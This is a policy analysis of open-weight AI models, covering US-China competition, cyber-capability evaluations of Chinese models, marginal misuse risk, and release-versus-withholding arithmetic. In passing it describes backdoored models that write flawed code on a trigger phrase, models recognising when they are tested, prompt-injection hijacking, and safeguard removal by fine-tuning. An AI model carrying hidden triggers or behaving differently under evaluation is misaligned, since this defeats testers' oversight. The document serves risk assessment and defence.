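The most obvious way a lead in open models might turn into national power is through chip sales. Software has to turn a model's calculations into instructions for a particular chip, and engineers can make the model run much faster by tuning the software to that chip. In *America's AI Debate Keeps Returning to the Same Key Question*, a Hudson Institute commentary, Hsu fears that popular open models will run best on Huawei's Ascend chips, and that customers will then buy those chips and stay with Chinese suppliers for the other technology they need. Engineers have already adapted versions of DeepSeek V4 to Huawei's hardware, and major Chinese models increasingly work on Chinese chips from the day of release.

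This looks realistic inside China. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, point out that open weights give Chinese chipmakers a model to optimise for. The argument is weaker abroad, because anyone who has the weights can do the same tuning. AMD, an American company, has adapted Kimi K3 to run on its own accelerators, so a Chinese laboratory's work now helps sell American chips. Hsu advises Washington to make the best open models run best on American and allied hardware, which does not require the models to be American.

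China also has few chips to spare, and leading Chinese AI founders think the shortage of computing power puts the country about two years behind the United States, according to Cheung and Wang. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* suggests that Qwen users might give more business to Chinese cloud companies, but also that Chinese start-ups struggle to serve users while training their next models. A start-up in that position has good reason to let other companies run its models, and those companies then collect the hosting revenue.

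Moonshot requires large hosts of Kimi K3 to sign a separate agreement, which is one way to recover some of that revenue. The House committees treat such licences as a sign that China has begun to charge for dependence it created with free models. But a host will accept the terms only as long as it cannot get an equally good model on easier terms, and several Chinese laboratories are competing to supply one.

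### Standards, opinions and goodwill

The Just Security essay predicts that the country whose models become the building blocks of AI will have lasting influence over security, standards and how systems work together. Some influence is already visible in the advances in model design and training that USCC credits to Chinese laboratories, which have become industry standards. But an American laboratory can adopt a published method without permission, so the inventors gain prestige and perhaps recruits but cannot block its use. Control over a standard more often comes from patents, certification or seats on the bodies that write it, and a popular model does not by itself provide any of these.

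Influence over what models say is easier to test. CAISI asks a model politically sensitive questions and measures the share of Chinese Communist Party talking points its answers agree with. Kimi K2 Thinking averaged about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English, and CAISI found minimal censorship in Spanish and Arabic. If other Chinese models behave the same way, the people outside China most exposed to the slant are the many who read Chinese. A developer building a product in Spanish or Arabic would pass on very little of it. Anyone with the weights can also retrain the model to answer differently, though few small firms will bother.

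Goodwill is the vaguest of the proposed gains. Gardels, in *China's Open AI Models Are Advancing Its Global Soft Power*, finds it paradoxical that a closed society is gaining goodwill around the world with open models while the most open society mostly makes proprietary ones. Tech Policy Press suggests that people who build on Chinese technology might view China more favorably. That is a reasonable guess, but download counts cannot confirm it, and goodwill based on free access may not last once people have to pay.

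### A supply for governments and armies

When a ministry or army uses a foreign company's closed model, the company or its government can end the service or restrict its uses. A ministry or army that has the model's weights can run it on an isolated network and change it as it likes. This is the only proposed gain that doesn't depend on adoption abroad.

The security of supply that open models offer does not depend on leadership either. Any government can download Kimi K3, even one hostile to China, and an American open model would be just as available to the Chinese army. A country that makes its own models has better reason to trust how they were trained and can commission new versions for its own needs. But the United States could also get both by contracting with a domestic closed developer to run its models on government servers. Open models therefore add the most security of supply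 for governments that have no frontier laboratory at home.

Nor do weights remove every dependence. The government still needs chips to run the model, and for most countries those are foreign too.

### Whether the best closed models are enough

Several American research institutes, including the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), which published Williams's warning, have argued that a lead in closed models may not be enough. In CSET's *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* (March 2026), Owen Daniels and Hanna Dohmen note that the American and Chinese governments' AI plans both now call for open models. They want the US government to counter China's influence with stronger support for American open models, revised export controls and incentives for companies to use permissive licences. Hsu goes furthest, writing that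 progress at the frontier "means little" if China can commercialise AI through open models.

They have a point about customers, since most users do not need the best model. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* ranks openness, along with performance on users' own tasks, near the top of what people consider when choosing a model. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China’s open source AI* says Chinese models offer roughly 90% of an American model's capabilities at a fraction of the cost.

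Whether the 90% figure is right depends on the test. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers what was probably the most capable open model at its release in June. GLM-5.2 correctly answered 91.4% of a set of graduate-level science questions, while the best American model in the comparison scored 95.5%. On a harder practical task, rewriting existing programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, about half the 80.1% of Claude Mythos Preview, a model to which Anthropic had given only limited access. On a test of building working attacks from known flaws in the Chrome browser's software, it scored 21.4% against 57.2%. An intelligence agency would notice these differences, though a firm that wants documents summarised may never do so.

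The British and American governments' testers found a similar gap when they examined Kimi K3 together in July. In their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), models had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the strongest American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, though the network had no defenders. On the Chrome test, it never gained the ability to run whatever code the attacker chooses, which is the most serious outcome. The strongest models gained it for about 20 of the 41 flaws.

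CAISI also converts test results into time. It combines many tests into one score, giving more credit for harder tasks, and looks for the American model that had a similar score earlier. Outside analysts make comparable estimates:

| Chinese model | Date | Area | Distance behind American or closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Tested April 2026 | Overall | About eight months |
| GLM-5.2 | Released June 2026 | Overall | About six months (similar to GPT-5.2) |
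| GLM-5.2 | Released June 2026 | Cyber | About four months (similar to Claude Opus 4.6) |
| GLM-5.3 | Released August 2026 | Cyber | Six to seven months |

The DeepSeek result is from CAISI, as reported in Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. The last row is from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI that uses different tests, so the rows should not be read as a trend.

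GLM-5.3 is the latest Chinese model that NIST's CAISI (now CAISSI) has assessed, according to NIST. The assessment, published on 17 September 2026, found it to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026), an analysis from Anthropic, goes further and likens the model's ability to build complete attacks to that of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier. Anthropic sells a competing product, but this finding does not make its own lead look large.

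CAISI's capability comparisons also overstate what the American models can do for ordinary customers. The testers switched off the models' outer layer of safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public versions refuse some of the tasks. The results are therefore a better guide to what the American government could do with the models than to what a security firm could buy.

The opposing argument is that a lead of several months in capability matters more than wide adoption. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* puts the American lead at roughly seven months and says it may be widening, because American companies use AI to speed up work on their next models. If so, a country that stays half a year behind will fall further behind in capability, since more progress fits into each half-year, and the popularity of its open models cannot make up for that.

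Helping developers attract money and talent may be the best-supported way that open models build national capability. Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, earned $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI, and one frontier training run can cost more than that. Investors have been willing to fill the gap. They valued Z.ai at $7 billion when it listed in January 2026 and at $65 billion in July, more than 600 times its 2025 revenue, although the share price also reflects sales that had doubled every year since 2022. Tech Policy Press similarly cites the attention DeepSeek received as evidence that open release can help a start-up attract money and talent.

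Open models can also hurt a rival's finances. Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy (2026), in *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?*, list undermining American laboratories' revenue among five explanations for China's strategy. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, describes Chinese prices as designed to undercut American competitors. The tactic is cheap for a country with little closed-model revenue to lose. An excellent American open model would also take customers from OpenAI and Anthropic, reducing the revenue that now funds America's lead at the frontier. Hsu wants America to lead both in open models and at the frontier but does not discuss this cost.

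The US and Chinese governments may want different things from AI. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told Congress that Chinese policymakers want a general-purpose technology to use across the economy, rather than artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at nearly any mental task. A cheap model that is six months old is often good enough for that purpose. The institutes' argument is therefore strongest on trade and on the choices of third countries, and much weaker on military power, where Amodei's worry about who has the most capable model still applies.

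### Dependence on a model already downloaded

The chairmen of the House committees compare Chinese models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. The House Intelligence Committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen think AI will be worse, because an inspector can find a radio on a tower more easily than a renamed model inside someone else's product.

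They are right about tracing, but the comparison exaggerates China's power to cut users off. A Chinese laboratory can cut off users of its own online service, but it can't stop a company from running weights the company has already downloaded to its own machines.

The company could lose access only to the next version, which matters for work near the frontier but hardly at all for sorting customers' emails. The House chairmen also warn that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. That would give China some leverage over companies that expected to upgrade, until they found another supplier. But it would also lead fewer companies to adopt Chinese models, and the leverage depends on that adoption.

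A downloaded model can also contain hidden problems. The House committees found that Chinese models' behaviour and security can differ in ways ordinary tests may miss. For example, a developer could train a model to write sound code except when a certain phrase appears in the request. Testers who don't know the phrase may never see the fault, even if they have the weights. Models from any country can carry this danger, but it matters more when the developer answers to a rival government.

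Ordinary weaknesses are easier to find, and CAISI's mixed results on those do not fit a blanket claim that Chinese models are insecure. One test concerns hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that an AI agent will read. None of the 31 publicly known attacks that CAISI tried hijacked GLM-5.2, a Chinese model. When an automated system searched for attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 appeared to resist attack for longer than other open models but not as long as closed American ones.

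GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests for help with hacking, even when testers used known tricks to get around its safeguards. But it never refused to continue on ten tasks that involved building attacks step by step without a stated criminal purpose. It answered sensitive biological questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks either. A company that builds a public service on one of these models therefore has to add its own restrictions.

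American buyers could avoid all these problems by using a good American open model, but the House committees found that none now competes on both price and performance. This gap is a better argument for American open-model leadership than the Huawei comparison. A competitive American model would help protect buyers against tampering and interruption, whether or not the rest of the world adopted it.

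### Countries that want to rely on neither power

Britain, India and the members of the European Union are unlikely to lead at the frontier of AI soon. They already depend on American closed models and do not want to swap that for dependence on China. They can keep any open model they download, whether it comes from the United States or China.

The Just Security essay observes that most governments, universities and start-ups will never have the resources to build a frontier model. They will adapt open ones to their own languages and laws. In April 2025 the Indian government chose Sarvam AI to build a national model. The following month Sarvam released a model that it had made by further training one from Mistral, the French developer. Singapore's national AI programme has built versions of its model for South-East Asian languages on Qwen and on models from Google and Meta. For such projects,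 where the original model came from matters less than its quality, its licence and how well it handles the local language.

In 2024 the Lords committee asked British ministers to explore a sovereign language model for public services, which the state could control. Starting from someone else's weights would be far cheaper than training a model from scratch. Unlike most countries, Britain also has a public body that can test the models it downloads, the AI Security Institute, which worked with CAISI to test Kimi K3.

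A foreign developer can still use its licence to exclude a country. When Meta released its Llama 3.2 models in September 2024, the licence gave companies based in the European Union no rights to the versions that could process images. Those companies could download the files but not lawfully build on them. Open weights are therefore more useful to a middle power when they come with a permissive licence, the kind Daniels and Dohmen want Washington to encourage.

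Middle powers gain most when both the United States and China publish good models, because neither can then impose conditions as easily. The Just Security essay warns that American limits on open release would push these countries towards Chinese models. That is likely if they want open weights and have no comparable alternative. But a country that has learned to adapt, host and test models can change suppliers more easily. As more countries learn to do this, both powers can expect less influence from supplying models.

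Countries that rely on other countries' open models could lose their supply of new ones. Kotasthane and colleagues, writing for an Indian think tank, attribute China's open releases partly to prestige and to rivalry with American laboratories, and either motive could fade. Mistral gives Europe its own supplier, and Hsu notes that it has released small speech models that run on phones and laptops. Those cover many everyday uses. But if China and the United States both stopped publishing their best models, Europe would need much more money and computing power to stay within a year of the frontier.

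## What publishing weights adds to the risk

Once someone downloads an open model, nobody can take the files back, so the supply is secure for ministries and criminals alike. But a release adds risk only if people can do more harm with the published weights than they could have done with whatever else was available to them.

### What a developer gives up

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) explains why a developer that publishes a model's weights loses most of its power to monitor use, ban users, repair safeguards and withdraw the model.

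Once the weights are published, the developer can no longer monitor use directly, because people run the model on their own machines or through a host. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that hosts know which models their customers run, so a developer could arrange some monitoring with them. But anyone with suitable hardware can run the model without a host.

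A licence can forbid harmful uses of published weights, but a criminal will ignore it and the developer may never find out. Keeping the weights among trusted people is also hard. Meta tried this with its first LLaMA model in early 2023, but copies soon reached the public.

People who run an open model don't have to keep its safeguards or install a safer version if the developer publishes one. Some safeguards are separate programs that check requests and answers, and whoever runs the model can leave them out. Developers build other safeguards into the model by training it to decline harmful requests, but users can remove those with further training. Casper and colleagues report that people have modified thousands of open text models specifically to disable safeguards.

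The clearest loss for a developer that publishes a model's weights is the ability to withdraw the model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and went back to the previous version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with its open model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month, because every existing copy would still have worked even if OpenAI had stopped distributing the files.

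The developer also has to make this decision before anyone knows everything the model can do. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns that tests at release do not settle how much harm a model could cause later, since other people can train it further. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report*, a review by over 100 experts, that models now recognise more often when someone is testing them, so testers may miss a dangerous ability. The developer of a closed model can still respond when such an ability comes to light.

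### Added risk compared with what?

Kapoor and colleagues define the marginal risk of open models as the extent to which they increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond closed models or technologies that already exist. They set out six steps for assessing it:

1. Name the threat, and say who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how large the risk already is without open models.
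3. Establish what defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Ask how easily defenders could adapt to the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They concluded that the studies had not shown what open models added to the dangers, not that the dangers were imaginary.

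In the first of their two worked examples, software that searches for security flaws, they judged the marginal risk low because attackers already had good tools for this, defenders could use the same tools, and nobody had shown that criminals were succeeding with open models. In the second, sexual images of real people made without their consent, they judged it considerable. People had long made such images with photo-editing software, but an open image model adapted to one person's face let people with no skill make them in large numbers. Many of these models ran on a phone or laptop, so limiting their spread was no longer feasible.

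The first judgement dates from February 2024 and depended partly on the lack of known cases. Attackers have since begun to make serious use of open models. The method is still sound because it requires anyone who calls a release dangerous or harmless to say what they are comparing it with. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, most evaluations still do not make this comparison systematically.

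Kimi K3 shows how much the choice matters. Its makers at Moonshot published the weights in the summer of 2026, shortly after British and American government testers had tried it on a simulated company network:

| Kimi K3 compared with | What its release added |
|---|---|
| Older hacking tools | The ability to carry out a whole attack on a small, weakly defended network, once given a way in |
| GLM-5.2, the best open model for hacking a month earlier | About six more steps of a 32-step attack, on average |
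| The best closed models with their safeguards off | No new ability, since those models got 11 or 12 steps further |

Regulators who compare each open model only with the one before it will see a series of small additions, even if the total change over a year is large. But if they compare models only with older tools, they will blame the newest release for abilities that anyone could already download.

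The comparison with closed models is the hardest, because criminals get the public versions with safeguards on, and UK AISI and CAISI tested different versions. How much more Kimi K3 helps a criminal therefore depends on how well those safeguards work, which this test did not measure.

The safeguards on closed models do not always work. According to Lawfare, OALABS Research obtained the working files of a single hacker who had used two closed models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, to break into at least 14 companies in partly automated attacks. If a criminal can already do this with closed models, an equally capable open model adds less risk than one would expect from its test scores. It still adds some, because Anthropic or OpenAI can close an account once they notice the misuse, but a developer cannot cut off someone running a downloaded model.

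### How far open models trail in hacking

If open models match closed ones at hacking after a few months, defenders have those months to prepare before attackers can get the same ability without safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured this lag by testing two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026.

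The first part of the study used 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. AISI has 96 such tasks but used a subset so it could compare the results with those of older models. It rated 18 of the 70 as suitable for a technical person with little security experience, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner and 8 for an expert. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

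The second part used simulated networks, which AISI calls cyber ranges. The main one was a company network with a 32-step attack, which the British and American testers later used for Kimi K3. Each model started with access to the network and had to plan and carry out the attack alone. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each.

| | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | Level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released 4 months earlier | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier |
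| Simulated network | Level with Opus 4.5, released just under 7 months earlier | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |
| Cost of a full network run | $46, against $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | $1.19, against $85 |
| Cost of a short task that both models always solved | $6.12, against $15.17 for Opus 4.6 | $0.28, against $12.50 for Opus 4.5 |

AISI concluded from these results that the best open models trail the frontier by four to seven months. The gap had been six to ten months in its internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025.

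The range fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro, which fell outside it on the simulated network. But DeepSeek's price could matter as much to an attacker as its ability. One full run with Opus costs about as much as 71 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. That helps a lot if the attacker can try many weakly protected targets and needs only one success, but it helps little against a target where the model always gets stuck at the same step.

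AISI states several limits to its findings. Its testers made no special effort to bring out the open models' full ability, so the results probably underestimate that ability slightly. The simulated networks had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI considers the network tests weaker evidence than the short tasks because it used only a few networks and could not tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or lost track of a long plan. The costs come from the developers' own price lists, although AISI ran the open models through other hosts. The results cover only hacking, not biology or any other subject. They also don't predict whether open models will match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

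In later tests, Kimi K3 completed the simulated company attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models succeeded in six and seven of ten. The security firm Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports a similar pattern in the firm's own tests, where the model kept track of long attacks much better than GLM-5.2 but solved none of the problems in the hardest set.

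AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, reports that on three new simulated networks with stronger security, Moonshot's next model performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published the weights in November, so the lag was about four months by launch date but five by the date when anyone could download the model and remove its safeguards.

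AISI thinks that the gap has broadly held since July while open models have become more capable. A five-month lag was fairly harmless when the best closed models could barely hack, but the same lag matters more as they improve. On 1 December, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described another jump in AI's hacking ability in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Two AI models had solved AISI's hardest network, which had no planted flaws, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). If the gap holds, open models could reach that level by the spring or summer of 2027.

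### What attackers have done with open models

Tests measure what a model can do in a laboratory, but harm also depends on who uses the model, against whom, and how well the targets protect themselves.

The NCSC had predicted that most attackers would adapt commercial and open models instead of building their own, and that capable open releases would probably lower the barriers to attacks. By November 2026 it was seeing this happen. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports the agency's finding that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. Attackers were using programs that security professionals had built to test their own defences by having an AI model plan and carry out an attack. The NCSC attributed the low cost of these attacks to the spread of such programs "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

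The resellers matter to the question of marginal risk because they sell unauthorised access to hosted models, which some attackers could have used even if nobody had published an open model. The NCSC did not say how many attacks relied on each route. Its findings are good evidence that open models help attackers, but they cannot show how many attacks would have happened anyway.

The agency also found that the attacks exploited familiar weaknesses, such as a forgotten password or an unprotected connection between two programs, and that security best practice would have prevented nearly all of them. The attacks were also noisy and easy to detect, though the NCSC warned that this might change. Open models had made known kinds of attack faster, cheaper and more persistent.

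That still increases the risk. An organisation that left a weakness open for years because nobody was likely to find it can no longer assume that nobody will. Good practice stops these attacks only where people follow it, and many small companies and public bodies do not. David Chismon, one of the NCSC's chief technology officers, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on.

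The total harm is harder to establish than the change in methods. Earlier in November, Martin (2026) wrote in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that companies were finding and repairing far more software flaws than before, but that experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in attackers exploiting them. This is compatible with the later warning, because AI-assisted attacks can become much more common without an equal rise in successful break-ins if some attackers have merely changed their tools, or if defenders repair the flaws first.

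The best-documented harm from open weights is the production of synthetic images of child sexual abuse. Casper and colleagues report that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making such images. These models are small and old compared with the ones that Amodei and the signatories of the July letter disagree about, so a rule that covered only the most capable new models would not apply to them. Copies already in circulation would keep working whatever governments decided.

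### Biological weapons

There is less evidence on biological weapons, though the possible loss is much greater. Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies from early 2024 in which language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding the information needed for an attack. They added that information might not be the main obstacle, and that governments might do better to intervene at a later stage.

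Developers have since become less confident. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This is weaker than evidence that the models would help, because the tests may have been too crude to tell.

The companies' response still matters for open models. A company that is unsure about a closed model can monitor the relevant requests and tighten the safeguards after releasing it, but it can do neither with an open model. It can try to keep dangerous biology out of an open model's training data, but experiments with this have had mixed results.

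Open models have also had time to catch up. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that they trail closed models by six to twelve months in general ability. At that rate, open models would have matched the closed models that worried developers in 2025 by the end of 2026. But an open model that matches a closed one in mathematics and programming may know less biology, and the lag in biology can't be inferred from AISI's figure for hacking. GLM-5.2 is willing to answer sensitive biological questions, but that doesn't show how much its answers would help. To find out, researchers would have to compare novices who have the open model with novices who have only the internet, on realistic tasks.

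The harm from a biological attack is also harder to undo than the harm from hacking. A software company can often repair a flaw within days, and a hospital can restore its records from a backup. Deaths in an epidemic are permanent, and Amodei's point that a vaccine or treatment may take years applies whether or not the weapon came from an open model. A small added chance of a biological attack could therefore outweigh many ordinary cyberattacks.

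### The case for putting severe risk first

Supporters of a risk-first policy can argue that some losses are so large and so hard to reverse that even a small added chance of one outweighs the benefits of openness. They do not need to show that catastrophe is likely to make this argument. A catastrophe could also destroy those benefits, because the companies that gain from cheap AI might no longer be able to operate.

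A simple calculation shows how small the chance could be. Suppose open models bring benefits of $25 billion a year, and suppose they could also make possible a catastrophe that costs $10 trillion. The loss is an illustrative figure, equal to 400 years of the benefit. The two sides balance when

added yearly chance × $10 trillion = $25 billion,

which gives a chance of 0.25%, or one in 400 each year. Over ten years this adds up to about 2.5%. If open models add more than that, the expected loss exceeds the benefit.

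The result depends on both assumptions. The $25 billion benefit is close to Nagle and Yue's estimate of what customers could have saved in 2025 but did not. They found that customers were already getting at most $1.23 billion in value from open models. But neither figure includes products that would not exist without open models, so the true benefit could be much larger.

| Yearly benefit | Break-even chance if the loss is $1 trillion | If it is $10 trillion | If it is $100 trillion |
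|---|---|---|---|
| $1.23 billion | 0.12% | 0.012% | 0.0012% |
| $25 billion | 2.5% | 0.25% | 0.025% |
| $250 billion | 25% | 2.5% | 0.25% |

The break-even chance is lower when we count how long the danger lasts. People use a model for a year or two, but its copies remain available for good. If one year's benefit of $25 billion comes with ten years of added danger, the break-even chance falls from 0.25% to 0.025% a year. This matters more in biology than in hacking, where an old model becomes less dangerous as people fix the flaws it can find.

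The other is that governments have good reason to pay more than the expected loss to avoid a disaster, just as a household pays more for fire insurance than it expects to claim. A country can manage a loss of $25 billion every year. A one-in-400 chance each year of losing $10 trillion has the same expected cost, but the country might not recover from that loss.

Because a developer cannot withdraw a model after publishing it, there is also reason to wait when the evidence is poor and publish later if the model proves safe enough. If all open models together are worth $25 billion a year, delaying one of them by six months costs at most $12.5 billion, and probably far less because users can keep using the others. The developer may also recover much of the lost adoption, since many customers switch models easily. The delay would be worth the loss if testers learned during those months that the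 model is dangerous.

### The reply

Critics can accept the arithmetic and still reject the conclusion, because nobody has measured the probability. Someone who believes that open models add a 1% yearly chance of a $10 trillion loss will want to stop releasing them, while someone who believes the chance is one in a million will see no problem. The calculation shows what probability each position requires, but it gives neither person a reason to change their mind. Most of the studies that Kapoor and colleagues reviewed had not established that open models added any risk, let alone how much.

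A rule that always put severe risk first would also forbid almost every release, because no developer can prove that the chance of catastrophe is zero. Supporters of such a rule therefore need a threshold, such as a dangerous ability that a test can detect, and a reason for setting it there. Bengio and colleagues call the underlying problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may entrench rules that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

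Withholding models also has risks. Defenders may need open models to keep up with attackers. Independent researchers use the weights for safety work that a closed service does not allow, and AISI does some of this research. Kapoor and colleagues also worry about the single points of failure that the July letter describes, and about a few companies deciding what everyone's AI may say. They acknowledge that their framework leaves out the benefits of release and the downsides of withholding.

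The probability in the calculation should therefore be the risk from publishing minus the risk from withholding. Suppose, again for illustration, that publishing a class of models brings a 0.3% yearly chance of a $10 trillion loss and withholding them brings a 0.1% chance. Publication adds 0.2 percentage points, which is below the break-even point of 0.25, although the total risk of 0.3% is above it. If withholding were more dangerous, the added risk would be negative, and a policy that put severe risk first would favour publication.

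Critics are right that this difference is unknown, but how strongly that uncertainty supports withholding a model depends on the danger. In hacking, most losses are recoverable, attackers have substitutes for any one model, and ordinary precautions stop nearly everything the NCSC has seen. The risk of hacking is therefore a weak reason to withhold an open model unless it can do something that no available model can. In biology, a single successful attack could do irreversible harm, and defences are slow. A developer whose tests cannot rule out serious help to novices has a much better reason to delay publication, even without a reliable estimate of how likely an attack is.

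## Whom withholding a model delays: a worked comparison

Withholding a model keeps it from defenders as well as attackers, and the defenders may have fewer alternatives. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) uses a mathematical model of this problem to compare release policies. Its inputs are illustrative assumptions, so its results cannot determine whether a developer should publish a particular model. But the comparison shows which facts would settle that question, and several of them seldom come up in the dispute over open models.

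### Three groups and four policies

Commey divides the people who might use a model into three groups. Skilled adversaries, such as a foreign intelligence service, can remove a model's safeguards and can also get a similar capability by stealing weights, training their own model or downloading a rival's. Casual attackers have little skill and misuse a model only when doing so is easy. Dispersed defenders are the many organisations and software maintainers who protect their own systems and whom laboratories are unlikely to select for early access.

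The policies differ in what they give each group:

| Policy | Skilled adversaries | Casual attackers | Dispersed defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | Have to find a substitute | Controls stop 96% of their misuse | Most have to find a substitute |
| Defender-first release | Have to find a substitute until publication | Controls stop 96% of their misuse until publication | A selected group starts early and the rest wait |
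| Open weights with safeguards | Get the model at once and remove the safeguards | Safeguards deter 62% of their misuse | Get the model at once, but safeguards cost them 13% of its protective value |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | Get the model at once | Get the model at once | Get the model at once |

The percentages are Commey's baseline assumptions. Commey scores each policy as its total benefits minus the harm, giving less weight to later years.

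### When withholding favours adversaries

Commey assumes that each group finds a substitute at a random time, with the same chance every week until it does. The baseline yearly rate is 0.95 for skilled adversaries and 0.70 for dispersed defenders. The average wait is one divided by the rate, or about 13 months for adversaries and 17 for defenders.

Call the adversaries' rate λ, the defenders' rate d, and the rate at which the future loses weight ρ. Commey sets ρ at 0.35 a year, so harm two years away counts about half as much as harm today. If a developer withholds a model, adversaries will have a substitute for a share λ/(λ + ρ) of the future, weighted in this way. That comes to 73% at the baseline. For defenders the share is d/(d + ρ), or 67%. The adversaries' advantage is the difference:

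λ/(λ + ρ) − d/(d + ρ) = ρ(λ − d) / [(λ + ρ)(d + ρ)]

Everything on the right-hand side is positive except possibly λ − d, so withholding a model gives skilled adversaries an advantage in access if and only if they find substitutes faster than defenders do. At the baseline, the advantage is about six percentage points.

The same rates show how much capability a release adds. Publication helps a group only if it would otherwise still be waiting, and the chance that adversaries are still waiting after t years is e^(−λt). Suppose the model is worth one unit of capability to anyone who has it. On average, publishing it at the start then adds:

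| Time since the decision | Added for skilled adversaries | Added for dispersed defenders |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| 1 year | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| 2 years | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 3 years | 0.06 | 0.12 |

Defenders gain more throughout because fewer of them would have found a substitute. But casual attackers gain the most, because Commey assumes that they hardly look for substitutes. A release with no safeguards therefore adds nearly a full unit for them, and this gain does not shrink over time.

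That last assumption often overstates the benefit of withholding, because a casual attacker can download another laboratory's open model instead. The full unit is realistic only when no comparable open model exists.

The result in favour of defenders is also easy to reverse. If the model is over 28% more useful for attack than for defence, adversaries gain more after a year at the baseline rates. Defenders might also find substitutes faster than adversaries do. In one of Commey's examples, defenders find them at a rate of 1.5 a year and adversaries at 0.2, so release adds 3.7 times as much capability for adversaries as for defenders.

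It is not obvious whether adversaries or defenders find a substitute faster in practice. When a Chinese laboratory publishes a strong model, both can download it on the same day. Commey's formula leaves out such shared releases because it assumes that each group finds its substitute independently. Adversaries are faster only if they have routes that defenders cannot or will not use. They can steal weights or buy access from an illegal reseller, and they can run a Chinese model without asking a legal department. A hospital may first have to check the licence, find the hardware and get its managers' approval.

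If a foreign state already has an adequate substitute, withholding a model does not affect that state's capability. The only remaining reasons to withhold it are to prevent misuse by others and to avoid irreversible losses. Commey's comparison then favours publishing with safeguards if the yearly gains to defenders and other users exceed those harms.

### What a head start achieves

A defender-first release works only if the selected defenders turn the model into working protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the model becomes public. Let μ be the rate at which the selected defenders do this and τ the length of the window in years. The probability that protection comes first is

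μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

The first factor is the chance that defenders beat adversaries in a race with no time limit. The second is the chance that either side finishes before the window closes. With Commey's baseline of μ = 2.5, the selected defenders need about five months on average. For a one-year window, their chance of finishing first and in time is 2.5/3.45 × (1 − e^(−3.45)) = 0.72 × 0.97, or about 70%.

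| Window | Adversaries need 13 months on average | They need 6 months | They need 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 42% | 38% | 31% |
| 6 months | 60% | 50% | 37% |
| 1 year | 70% | 55% | 38% |
| No publication | 72% | 56% | 38% |

Most of the protection comes in the first six months, and a longer window helps little when adversaries are fast. The defenders' speed matters more. If defenders need two years on average and adversaries need three months, a one-year window succeeds only 11% of the time, and never publishing the model would hardly improve on that.

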